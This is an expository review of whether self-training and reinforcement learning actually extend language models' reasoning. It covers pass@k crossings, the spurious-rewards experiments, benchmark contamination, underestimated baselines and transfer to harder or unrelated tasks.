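Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 30% of its tries and, when judging its own answers, accepts 60% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It keeps 32% of all answers (0.18 right + 0.14 wrong), and 56% of those are right (0.18 / 0.32). That is 26 points above the original 30%, so the gap is 26 points, and the relative gap is 37.5%. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero however strict it was.

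If training closely reproduces the filtered distribution, accuracy should rise by about the size of the gap. In the first round, two of Song and colleagues' models improved by more than that. The researchers traced the extra improvement to the models giving more answers in the required format, not to better judgement.

Self-improvement depends partly on whether answers are easier to check than to find, but a check that is simple in principle may still be beyond a particular model. On trivia questions, recognising a correct fact requires knowing it, and the gain from filtering stayed below one point for Qwen2 models of every size, even though the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. Sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, and filtering raised the score of the largest Qwen2 model, with 72 billion parameters, from 8.8% to about 26%, but the smaller models gained practically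 nothing.

Song and colleagues also ran repeated rounds on GSM8K with four Qwen1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose over the rounds for small k and fell for large k, as in the 100-problem example. The researchers suspect that the model rejects rare correct answers and so settles on wrong ones for some questions.

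### When base models overtake trained ones

The same pattern appears in models trained with an outside check, although such a check should prevent that mistake because it accepts a correct answer however rare that answer is. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. Most of the models used for mathematics were Qwen2.5 versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

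The trained models solved more problems with one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 tries. Over a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries (pass@256) gradually fell.

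Training makes a model's answers less varied, so Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's by a standard measure. This helped a little, but the base model still led at large k. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also helped only slightly.

Yue and colleagues found that the base model could solve almost every problem on the AIME 2024 exam that the trained model could solve. They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them. This second finding is weaker evidence because it comes from only two problems.

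The same study also tested distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model scored well above its base model at every number of tries. This shows that the test can detect new ability, which makes its failure to find any after reinforcement learning more informative.

The results also suggest that sharpening alone could have raised pass@1 much further, without the model solving any problem the base model could not already solve. Across six reinforcement learning methods, the trained model's pass@1 was still 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256 on new problems of the kind used in training.

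Later studies have found the same crossing, but some add little evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@1 for Qwen3-14B rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, and calls the answer decisive. Those fractions match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the fall may be a single problem. In the self-judged puzzle loop that Qi and colleagues ran, pass@32 stayed flat as pass@1 rose, which fits sharpening without any loss in the range of problems the model can solve.

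### A test in a small programming language

Yue and colleagues studied reinforcement learning. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, asked the same question about a STaR-type loop. The model sees two examples of a text transformation and writes a short program to perform it. An interpreter then tests the program on examples the model has not seen.

Suppose the two visible examples turn "Alan Turing" into "Turing" and "Kurt Gödel" into "Gödel". A program that takes the last word fits both, and so does one that deletes the first five characters. Only the first turns "Grace Hopper" into "Hopper". The second program fails on the hidden examples, so an answer that fits only the visible ones earns no credit.

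The starting model was a compressed version of Qwen3-4B already trained on programs with up to three parts. In each round, the current model attempted new tasks, and the next model trained only on that round's programs that passed on the hidden examples. Strozzi ran two rounds without using a larger model and tested the models on 200 easier tasks, with up to three parts, and 200 harder ones, with up to four.

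| Task set | Tries per task | Before self-training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

On the easier tasks, going from 8 to 64 tries added 22 points for the starting model and 8.5 for the trained one. Strozzi repeated the whole loop in four training runs, and in every run the starting model solved more tasks at 64 tries on both sets. Its lead ranged from 6 to 13 tasks on the easier set and from 7 to 15 on the harder one.

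Strozzi calls it amplification when a training loop brings out what the starting model could already do, and compounding when gains grow from round to round or the trained model passes the starting model's limit. Averaged over the four runs, the gain in pass@8 fell from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on the easier tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones. In the original run, however, the model solved eight more of the harder tasks after each round, so not every run shows the slowdown on that set.

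The training data became more varied even as the trained model solved fewer tasks within 64 tries. The number of different correct programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05 between rounds. A developer could not have detected the loss by counting distinct solutions in the training set, and might even have been reassured by the count.

The experiment used one model with 4 billion parameters, one small language and only two rounds. Strozzi split the examples into visible and hidden ones only once to measure the 64-try scores, and acknowledges that four runs are too few for a reliable interval. The loop also had no way to explore beyond what the model already produced, so amplification may be a property of this kind of loop rather than of self-training in general. Within those limits, the crossing is fairly convincing because it appeared in every run and the interpreter's checks are exact.

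### Sound solutions or lucky guesses

The case for sharpening relies on success with many tries, but a model given many tries can also succeed by guessing. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 256 tries about 23% of the time, and in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. A model that can rule out most of the numbers would guess right more often.

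Guessing probably helps the base model more than the trained one, because varied answers are more likely to include a correct guess, while a model that has settled on a wrong answer tends to repeat it. Tests that check only final answers may therefore exaggerate how much training narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model could solve, those it got right on fewer than 5% of its tries. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Both models therefore solved most of these problems at least once by sound reasoning rather than guessing, but the AIME sample is tiny, and guessing matters most there.

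Programming tests give better evidence than mathematics, since a program that passes a good set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in programming, as did Strozzi, who also measured how much a weaker check would have overstated the model's success. With 64 tries, the starting model found a program that fitted the two visible examples on 79.0% of the easier tasks, but a correct one on only 68.0%. Guessing may account for part of the base models' lead in mathematics, but it cannot easily explain the programming results.

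Even a sound solution at very large k is weak evidence of what a model can do in practice. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited tries. If the sampling program never excludes unlikely tokens, a language model gives every possible text some probability. Taken literally, the definition would then put every problem with a correct answer inside the boundary from the start, and no training could expand it. Yue and colleagues similarly acknowledge that random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. A claim that a model cannot solve a problem is therefore useful only if it specifies the number of tries.

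### Problems that the base model never solved

The best-known evidence that training can extend a model's reach comes from ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning that Liu, Diao and colleagues published in 2025. They trained for thousands of steps on a wide range of tasks. They also limited how far the model could move from a reference copy, and replaced the copy from time to time. As Strozzi summarises their claim, the training raised pass@k at small and large k alike and solved problems on which the base model had failed at every number of tries. The model also coloured graphs larger than any it had trained on. (The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match.)

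*The Invisible Leash* (2025), which shares two authors with ProRL, Ximing Lu and Yejin Choi, retested ProRL's model. On hard graph-colouring problems, the model answered 96% correctly with one try, compared with 12% for its base model. On some tasks it also solved problems that the base model had not. Across six comparisons of base and trained models, including models from other training projects, the trained models kept roughly 93% to 99% of the problems that the base models could solve, but lost more problems than they added. These results support ProRL's claim for selected tasks but contradict it as a general description of such training.

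Mayilvahanan and colleagues built MATH-Beyond to test directly whether a trained model can solve problems that its base model cannot. They started with 53,682 competition problems and kept only those with whole-number answers that a program could check reliably. From these they selected problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in 16 tries, took a random sample, and confirmed the listed answers with stronger models from OpenAI. They then gave each of a large group of open models 1,024 tries at each remaining problem. The final benchmark has 181 problems, each of which at least one model in the group failed to solve. A trained model's expansion rate is the share of its base model's unsolved problems that it can solve within 1,024 tries.

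| Trained model | Method | Unsolved by base model | Now solved | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 | 7.8% |
| ProRL, version 2 (longer training) | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 | 9.6% |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 | 5.2% |
| Skywork-OR1 | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 | 58.9% |
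| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 | 66.4% |

On MATH-Beyond, ProRL's models solved a few problems that their base model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, though the base model might solve some of them in another 1,024. The longer training added only two problems. These gains are small, given that the main claim for ProRL is that it expands the range of problems a model can solve. But MATH-Beyond contains only mathematics, so it does not refute ProRL's most striking results, which were on puzzles such as graph colouring.

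Skywork-OR1 did better, perhaps because its training encouraged more varied answers, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest. But it is also a larger model with a different set of unsolved problems, so the comparison cannot show why it did better. The distilled models' results show that small models can solve the problems after training on suitable solutions, although their training differed in other ways too.

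Mayilvahanan and colleagues chose problems that the base model had failed, so their benchmark can show that a trained model solves new problems but not that it has lost the ability to solve others. The exam that Schröder reused for the Lua loop has a similar limitation.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model became able to solve during training and which it stopped being able to solve. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable, both on a held-out benchmark and among problems of the kind used in training. As training went on, losses increasingly offset these gains, so a test at the end would have shown only the net result.

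*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a sharper contrast before and after reinforcement learning, in a model that reads images of mazes. The base model never solved mazes of five or more steps, even with 512 tries. The trained model could handle mazes of up to about six steps, and solved about 10% of those with two turns, which the base model had consistently failed. Both this study and *The Invisible Leash* found new abilities on structured puzzles, which use the same few operations in every problem.

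That may not be a coincidence. A filter can only keep solutions the model produces, so the model must learn to solve the problems it always fails from its successes on others. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right independently with probability 0.3. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million, so it would almost certainly fail in 1,024 tries. If practice on shorter problems raises the probability to 0.9 per step, the model solves the long problem 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues for this explanation, and counts the result as a new capability because the base model did not produce the complete solution.

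On this view, the distinction between new ability and greater reliability depends partly on whether we measure single steps or whole solutions. The base model could already do every step, and training only made each one more reliable, but the ten-step solution is new for any practical purpose. This mechanism requires problems that break into shared steps and a training loop that gives the model practice on them. It does not help when the model cannot do an essential step at all.

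Training time may also matter. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that reinforcement learning first concentrates on solutions that already work, which narrows the range of problems the model can solve, and that longer training can then widen it. This could reconcile ProRL with Yue and colleagues, but longer training solved only two more problems on MATH-Beyond, which is weak support for the proposal.

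Other loops avoid the limit by bringing in something from outside. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reward alone mostly brings out what a model can already do, and that new ability requires combining reward with search, interaction or new information. Schröder's Lua loop brought in new information by training on the interpreter's answers. Sharpening therefore applies less to that loop than to one that trains only on the model's own correct answers.

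### What reliability is worth

A loop that only sharpens still produces a much better model for people who ask a question once and read one answer, which is how most people use language models. In the 100-problem example, such a person would get 30 right answers from the base model and 75 from the trained one, and would have little reason to mind that the trained model had lost the ability to solve five problems.

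The base model can match the trained model only if it gets more tries and has a way to pick out the right answer. When a program can test the answers, six tries per problem are enough in this example, which takes roughly six times the computation. A problem that the model solves once in 100 tries takes, on average, 100 times the computation of a single attempt, and training the model to solve it routinely saves most of that computation on every later use.

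Without an outside check, choosing the final program requires judgement. Strozzi trained a second copy of the model to choose among programs that fitted both visible examples. Compared with a simpler selection rule, this raised the share of tasks with a correct final choice by an average of 9.1 points. After self-training, the candidate programs differed less often, so the second copy had less to choose from. Developers who combine training with search may therefore find that one reduces the benefit of the other.

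Losing the ability to solve some problems harms such systems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that search and repeated attempts can use a correct answer only if the model still sometimes produces one. It recommends reporting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model lost, alongside the final score. The loss also matters when the training loop is meant to continue, because the model can regain a lost problem only if practice on other problems makes it solvable again.

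## Gains that come from the test: leaked items, answer format and weak baselines

A loop that only sharpens a model still helps it work out more problems correctly, but some reported gains may amount to less than that. A score can rise because the model recalls test questions it saw before the loop began, or because training brings out a habit that suits the test. A gain can also appear because the researchers measured the base model in a way that understated what it could already do. An experiment with random rewards gave reason to take all three possibilities seriously.

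### Rewarding answers at random

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with several reward rules, keeping nearly everything else the same. The base model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| An answer earns a reward if | Gain in points | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| it matches the base model's majority vote | 27.1 | 76.5% |
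| it matches a majority vote that was wrong | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| a coin flip says so | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| it puts anything at all in the box for the final answer | 13.8 | 63.2% |

The coin flip carries no information about the answers, yet it produced almost three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain in the first row. Researchers who had tested only the first row's method would have credited that whole gain to learning from correct answers, and if they had tested only the second, they might have concluded that votes can replace an answer key.

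Random rewards should not cause this under REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement learning method. If the reward doesn't depend on the answer, the average update is a constant times the average of ∇ log π(answer), which is zero when the model samples the answers itself. Random rewards then change the model without pushing it in any particular direction.

On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other reward rules changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The effect also depended on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues then tried the voting method of Zuo and colleagues on ten models. Qwen models made strong gains, while the rest often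 made none.

### Questions the model has seen before

The difference between the two AIME exams suggests that the older questions had leaked. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the beginning of a test question and letting them continue. One MATH-500 question asks how many integers n > 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of this question, which ends before 2^24 appears, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest word for word and solved it. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question.

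The researchers repeated this with whole benchmarks. The table shows the share of questions that each model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the question's text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
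| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A test of this kind needs a comparison model, because some endings are easy to guess. Even Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 questions and 10% of AIME 2025 questions when shown 80% of the text. Guessing is unlikely to explain a completion rate above 50% when 40% of the question is missing. The Minerva row shows that a test can be several years old without having leaked in this way.

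Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also answer many MATH-500 questions from partial text. It got 72.2% right when given the complete questions and 53.6% when given only the first 60% of each. Wu and colleagues contrast the 53.6% with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but that model got only 1.6% of the complete questions right in the same set-up, so it could not have shown much recall. The instruction-trained Llama is a fairer comparison. Its score fell from 43.6% to 15.0%, a drop of about two-thirds, compared with about a quarter for Qwen.

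### How a loop can bring out memorised answers

Leaked test questions can produce a gain even when developers keep every test question out of a loop's training data. The model already saw the leaked questions during pretraining on web text, so the loop can raise the score just by changing how the model answers.

Suppose a model recalls 70% of the leaked answers when it writes in the style of the solutions it saw in earlier training, and 30% when it writes in another style. If it uses each style half the time, it scores 50% on those items. A self-training loop then trains it on quite different problems, and it starts using the first style in 95% of its answers. Its score on the leaked items rises to 68%, even though a search of the loop's training data would find no test questions.

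Wu and colleagues propose a similar explanation for the gains from random rewards. They found that the numbers in correct MATH-500 answers already had high probability before training, but the required answer format did not. Once training had taught the format, the remembered answers could be marked correct.

A model that can finish a test question from its opening words could also reproduce that question when it writes its own training problems. This is a good reason to compare generated text with the test, as Alemohammad and colleagues did.

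### An arithmetic test that nobody could have memorised

To see what the rewards do when recall is impossible, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions. It combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A five-step example is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

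which comes to about 8586.0004. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and tested it on another 300, once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step ones.

Exact answers to these problems are rare, so the researchers gave partial credit. If the model's answer is a, the true answer is b and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1).

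An answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75 when the true value is 100, and an answer of 90 earns 0.45.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the base model's best result from 16 tries. With random rewards, training was unstable. The model made small gains on five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attributed to answer format, but the gains faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding bad answers and penalising good ones quickly ruined the model.

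Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked questions, not mathematical strength, explain the gains from random rewards. Their evidence that MATH-500 had leaked is strong. Their evidence that the leak explains the gains is weaker, because the arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. It contains no word problems, it uses a graded reward, and the habits that help with competition mathematics may not help on it. New competition problems would make a better comparison, but the main evidence from such problems comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions.

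### Habits that happen to suit the test

Shao and colleagues favour a different explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its reasoning as a Python program, although it cannot run it. Before training, about 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained such code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training raised the share with code above 90%, even when the rewards were random. The score also rose when the researchers encouraged code in other ways, such as through the prompt.

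Their figures show roughly how much of the gain this habit can explain. The base model used code in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest, for an overall score of 49.4%. With the same accuracy for each type, it would have scored 57.6% if it had used code in 90% of answers, and 60.9% if it had used code in all of them. The model trained on random rewards scored 70.8%. More frequent code can therefore account for at most about half the gain, unless training also made the code more accurate.

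Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of a limit in GRPO, the training method in these experiments. Once an update has moved a token's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, GRPO ignores any reward that would push it further in the same direction. Within the limits, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards cancel. Outside them, only the push back towards the old value remains. A token with probability 0.85 can fall by more than 20%, but it cannot rise by that much, since a 20% rise would take it to 1.02. The push back can therefore only raise its probability. A token at 0.5 can cross either limit, so it gains little.

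The first version of *Spurious Rewards* did not settle on a mechanism, but a February 2026 revision adopts this one, which Shao and colleagues call a clipping bias. Wu and colleagues also accept it. The two groups disagree about whether it amplifies a way of reasoning or remembered answers, though it could well do both.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced the bias in a problem that involved no language. They had a program choose repeatedly between two options that had the same average reward. Training with REINFORCE did not push the program towards either option, while training with GRPO moved it towards whichever option it had favoured at the start.

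Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derived limits on the size of the bias from clipping and concluded that it carries no meaningful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, which does not by itself make them better. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. QwQ comes from the Qwen team, so only Llama is a separate family. Leaks alone do not easily explain Llama's gain, because it could complete few MATH-500 questions.

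Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to memorization, while Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, point to how well the model suits the task. One experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with strings of random tokens and rewarded answers at random. The final accuracy of an OLMo-2 model depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the random tokens. The same was true of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training had no real problems or meaningful rewards from which the models could learn mathematics, so the instruction must have drawn on something already in them.

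*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and calls it open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. Whichever explanation is right, if a coin flip can add 21 points, a gain of that size on this model and test is no evidence that the model learned anything from the filter.

### A base model measured too low

All the gains in the *Spurious Rewards* table are measured from a baseline of 49.4%, which is open to question. Qwen's chat template adds markers and standard phrases around each question to format it as a turn in a conversation. Instruction-trained models are trained with this template, unlike base models. Wu and colleagues measured MATH-500 scores with and without the template, choosing the most likely token at each step.

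| Model | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.2% | 72.8% |

Removing the template raised the untrained mathematics model's score by 21.6 points, slightly more than training on random rewards did. Without the template, the untrained model scored 72.2%, compared with 70.8% for the model trained on random rewards. Training on correct answers still gives a higher score, but its lead over the untrained model shrinks from 29.1 points to 6.3. The comparison is rough because the two groups ran their own tests. It is also slightly unfair to the trained models, which might score higher without the template too.

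The reward for putting any answer in the answer box, right or wrong, added 13.8 points.

In a 2025 critique, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for the same problem in seven widely discussed reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the score each paper reported for the model before training with official or standardised results. In most of the papers, the reported starting score was so low that the size of the real improvement was unclear, and in several, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when measured properly. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could have produced those gains without training.

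They compared published numbers without re-running the models, so they don't know whether a test set-up that raises the base model's score by 15 points would raise the trained model's score by as much. If it did, the gain would survive. Only testing both models under the same conditions can settle this.

### Re-running the published gains

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They chose the best sampling settings for each model, used suitable prompts, and extracted answers with a program that recognises equivalent expressions, so that 1/2 would count as correct if the answer key had 0.5. They averaged results over ten runs for the small benchmarks and three for the others. The table shows three reinforcement learning projects that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along with Qwen's own instruction-trained version.

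| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.3% | 17.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 30.1% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| LIMR | 76.5% | 34.9% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 34.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Instruction-trained version | 82.9% | 35.0% | 15.7% | 10.7% |

On MATH-500, the three projects gained between 12 and 15 points, though none matched the instruction-trained version. On AIME 2024, LIMR gained 10 points and Oat-Zero gained 7, but on AIME 2025 no project's score changed by more than two points. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older exam. Leaked questions would produce the same pattern, and a harder exam might too, since a model that solves fewer than one problem in ten has little chance to show a moderate improvement.

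Scores on Minerva rose by 13 to 18 points. Leaked questions are an unlikely cause, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the test's questions from memory. Some of the rise may come from answer format.

Other claims did worse. Open-RS started from a small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and its developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the re-run, its three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the starting model, and the differences were not statistically significant. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, held up much better, rising from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025.

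Even a careful re-run can underestimate a base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recorded 0% on AIME 2025 for the general Qwen2.5-7B and 15.7% for Open Reasoner Zero, a model trained from it. Wu and colleagues got 7.9% from the same base model by leaving out the template and averaging over 16 answers. Against that baseline, training roughly doubled the score, which is still impressive but a smaller gain than a rise from 0%.

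The same correction applies to training loops that label their own data. Zuo and colleagues reported a 211% improvement for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, from a starting score of 12.9%. If the base model's true score is closer to the 20.7% in the re-run, the improvement is about 94%. On MATH-500, their starting score was 46.7%, which is 18 points below the re-run and 25 points below the score without a template.

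Scoring software also affects results. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested one model on AIME 2024 with two common evaluation programs under otherwise identical settings and got 22.2% and 17.7%, while a second model scored 26.6% with both. The limit on answer length also matters, because an answer cut off before the end usually counts as wrong.

Later gains tend to look modest when researchers measure the base model well. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B starts at 58.8% on MATH-500 and reaches between 63.6% and 65.4% with three versions of reinforcement learning. The paper also reports that a model that always guesses 2, a popular answer, gets 2.69% of the MATH training problems right, which is too little to explain the gains discussed here.

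### What each check misses

Tests written after a model's training data was collected are the most direct protection against leaks, but they don't remove errors caused by answer format. If researchers test a base model in a template it was not trained on, its score will be too low and the measured gain too large, whether the test is new or old. New tests are also often short, and they are only clean for models trained on earlier data. AIME 2025 was a clean test for Qwen2.5, but its questions may be in the training data of any model that uses web text collected after February 2025.

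Altering the items can keep an old test useful. If 2^36 replaces 2^24 in the perfect-power question, the correct answer changes from 7 to 8, and a model that has memorised the original will still answer 7. A generator like the one for arithmetic can supply as many new problems as needed. However, changing the numbers can make a problem harder, so a lower score on the altered version does not prove memorisation. It is more important to compare the gains on the two versions. If a loop lifts a model from 50% to 75% on the original questions and from 40% to 62% on altered ones, the model scores lower on the altered set both before and after the loop, but 22 of the 25 points gained remain. Altered items also fail to detect a model that has memorised the method and fills in new numbers, and generated items tend to cover a narrow range of skills.

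Searching for signs of memorization takes less work, but a negative result means little once a model has had further training. Wu and colleagues report that Qwen3-14B-Base could complete 43.6% of MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of each, while the finished Qwen3-14B completed only 7.4%. The finished model had presumably seen the same text and was just less likely to continue a question instead of answering it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise reports that detection scores mostly fell after reinforcement learning. Developers should therefore run this check on the base model, before the loop starts.

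Fair prompts and a tolerant answer parser correct weak baselines, but no single prompt is neutral. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-trained models do worse without their template, while Qwen's base models do much better without it. It is sensible to try several prompts on each model, choose the best on separate problems and report the results. However, this does not remove the effect of leaked items and may even increase it. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly without the template and 20.2% with it. The 72.2% baseline may therefore be a fair starting point for measuring what training added but a poor measure of how well the model reasons.

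Repeating the training on a second model family shows whether a gain depends on peculiarities of the first. Most loops in this field run on Qwen models, so this check would catch many such gains. However, a method that works may still fail to help a weaker model. On the arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not beat the best of its own 16 untrained tries, even when trained with correct rewards. A gain in both families is not conclusive either, since both can learn from the same leaked pages.

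The version of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning also recommends repeating the training with meaningless rewards as a control. This is probably the most useful addition for a self-generated data loop, because it covers leaks, habits and format at once. In a loop that fine-tunes on kept answers, the equivalent is to keep answers at random. Costello and colleagues did something close to this when they trained on unfiltered solutions, and got a little under a third of their first-round gain. The control does not separate the three causes, and its result depends on the training method, since GRPO can drift under random rewards where REINFORCE should not. But if the real filter does no better than the random one, selecting for correct answers did not produce the gain.

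## What happens on tasks the loop did not train on

If a loop's gain passes these checks, the model has become better at the kind of problem it practised, but it may be no better, or even worse, at anything else. A test on other tasks can show different things depending on how far those tasks are from the training data. The table grades that distance for a loop that trains on GSM8K's word problems.

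| Distance from the training data | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| New items of the same kind | GSM8K's held-out word problems |
| Harder items of the same kind | Word problems with 15 steps instead of two to eight |
| Another benchmark in the subject | Algebra problems from MATH |
| Another subject | Questions about chemistry |
| Unrelated skills | Working out which person a pronoun refers to |

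Researchers often call everything below the first row "out-of-distribution" or "out-of-domain", so the same label can cover both a slightly longer addition problem and a different school subject.

A lack of transfer is easy to confuse with a loss of ability. Suppose a model answers 60% of chemistry questions correctly before it trains on word problems. If it still answers 60% correctly afterwards, the gain on word problems did not transfer, but the training did not hurt its chemistry score. If it answers 45% correctly, the developer has to weigh that loss against the gain. The score can also fall without a loss of ability. After training on thousands of solutions that end in a number, the model may answer a multiple-choice chemistry question with a number instead of a letter, even if it can still work out the answer.

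### Harder problems of the same kind

Transfer to harder items has the best support. STaR's model solved sums longer than any in its training, and the gains from Qi and colleagues' self-judged loop extended to larger puzzles. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports transfer to much harder items. By training on their own answers, standard transformers, the architecture behind most language models, progressed from adding 10-digit numbers to adding 100-digit numbers, with no apparent levelling off. The method also worked on string copying and mazes.

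The method depends on a controlled curriculum that makes the problems harder little by little. A model that has only learned to add 10-digit numbers would probably get almost every 100-digit sum wrong, and a vote among wrong answers does not help. On slightly longer sums, it only has to repeat a familiar procedure a few more times, so many of its answers should be right. It trains on those answers, and then the sums get longer again. The curriculum supplies problems just beyond what the model has mastered, but not their answers. In R-Zero, by contrast, the model has to find such problems itself.

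Errors can still build up. Suppose each round adds one digit, 1% of the new labels are wrong, and every error carries over into all later rounds. After 90 rounds, 0.99^90, or about 40%, of the labels would be right. Lee and colleagues used simple filters to limit these errors, including majority votes and length thresholds. The sum of two 20-digit numbers has 20 or 21 digits, so a program can reject a 17-digit answer without knowing the correct one.

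They report that filtering for correct examples led to exponential improvement beyond the original training range. If each round really gains more than the last, this loop is a rare case. Schröder did not find the same with Lua. But the tasks are unusually favourable. One exact rule covers sums of every length, and researchers can raise the difficulty one digit at a time. Few subjects allow such fine control, and the ability to add 100-digit numbers is weak evidence of any skill other than addition.

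### From word problems to algebra

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) tested whether gains on one mathematics benchmark carry over to another. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B for five rounds on each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH and MBPP. (The Wu and colleagues who looked for leaked questions in Qwen models are a different group.)

In the first round, the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions included in each dataset. In each later round, the latest model wrote 50 answers to every training problem, and the researchers checked them against the known answers. They compared three ways of updating the model: fine-tuning on correct answers, preference training, and alternating between the two.

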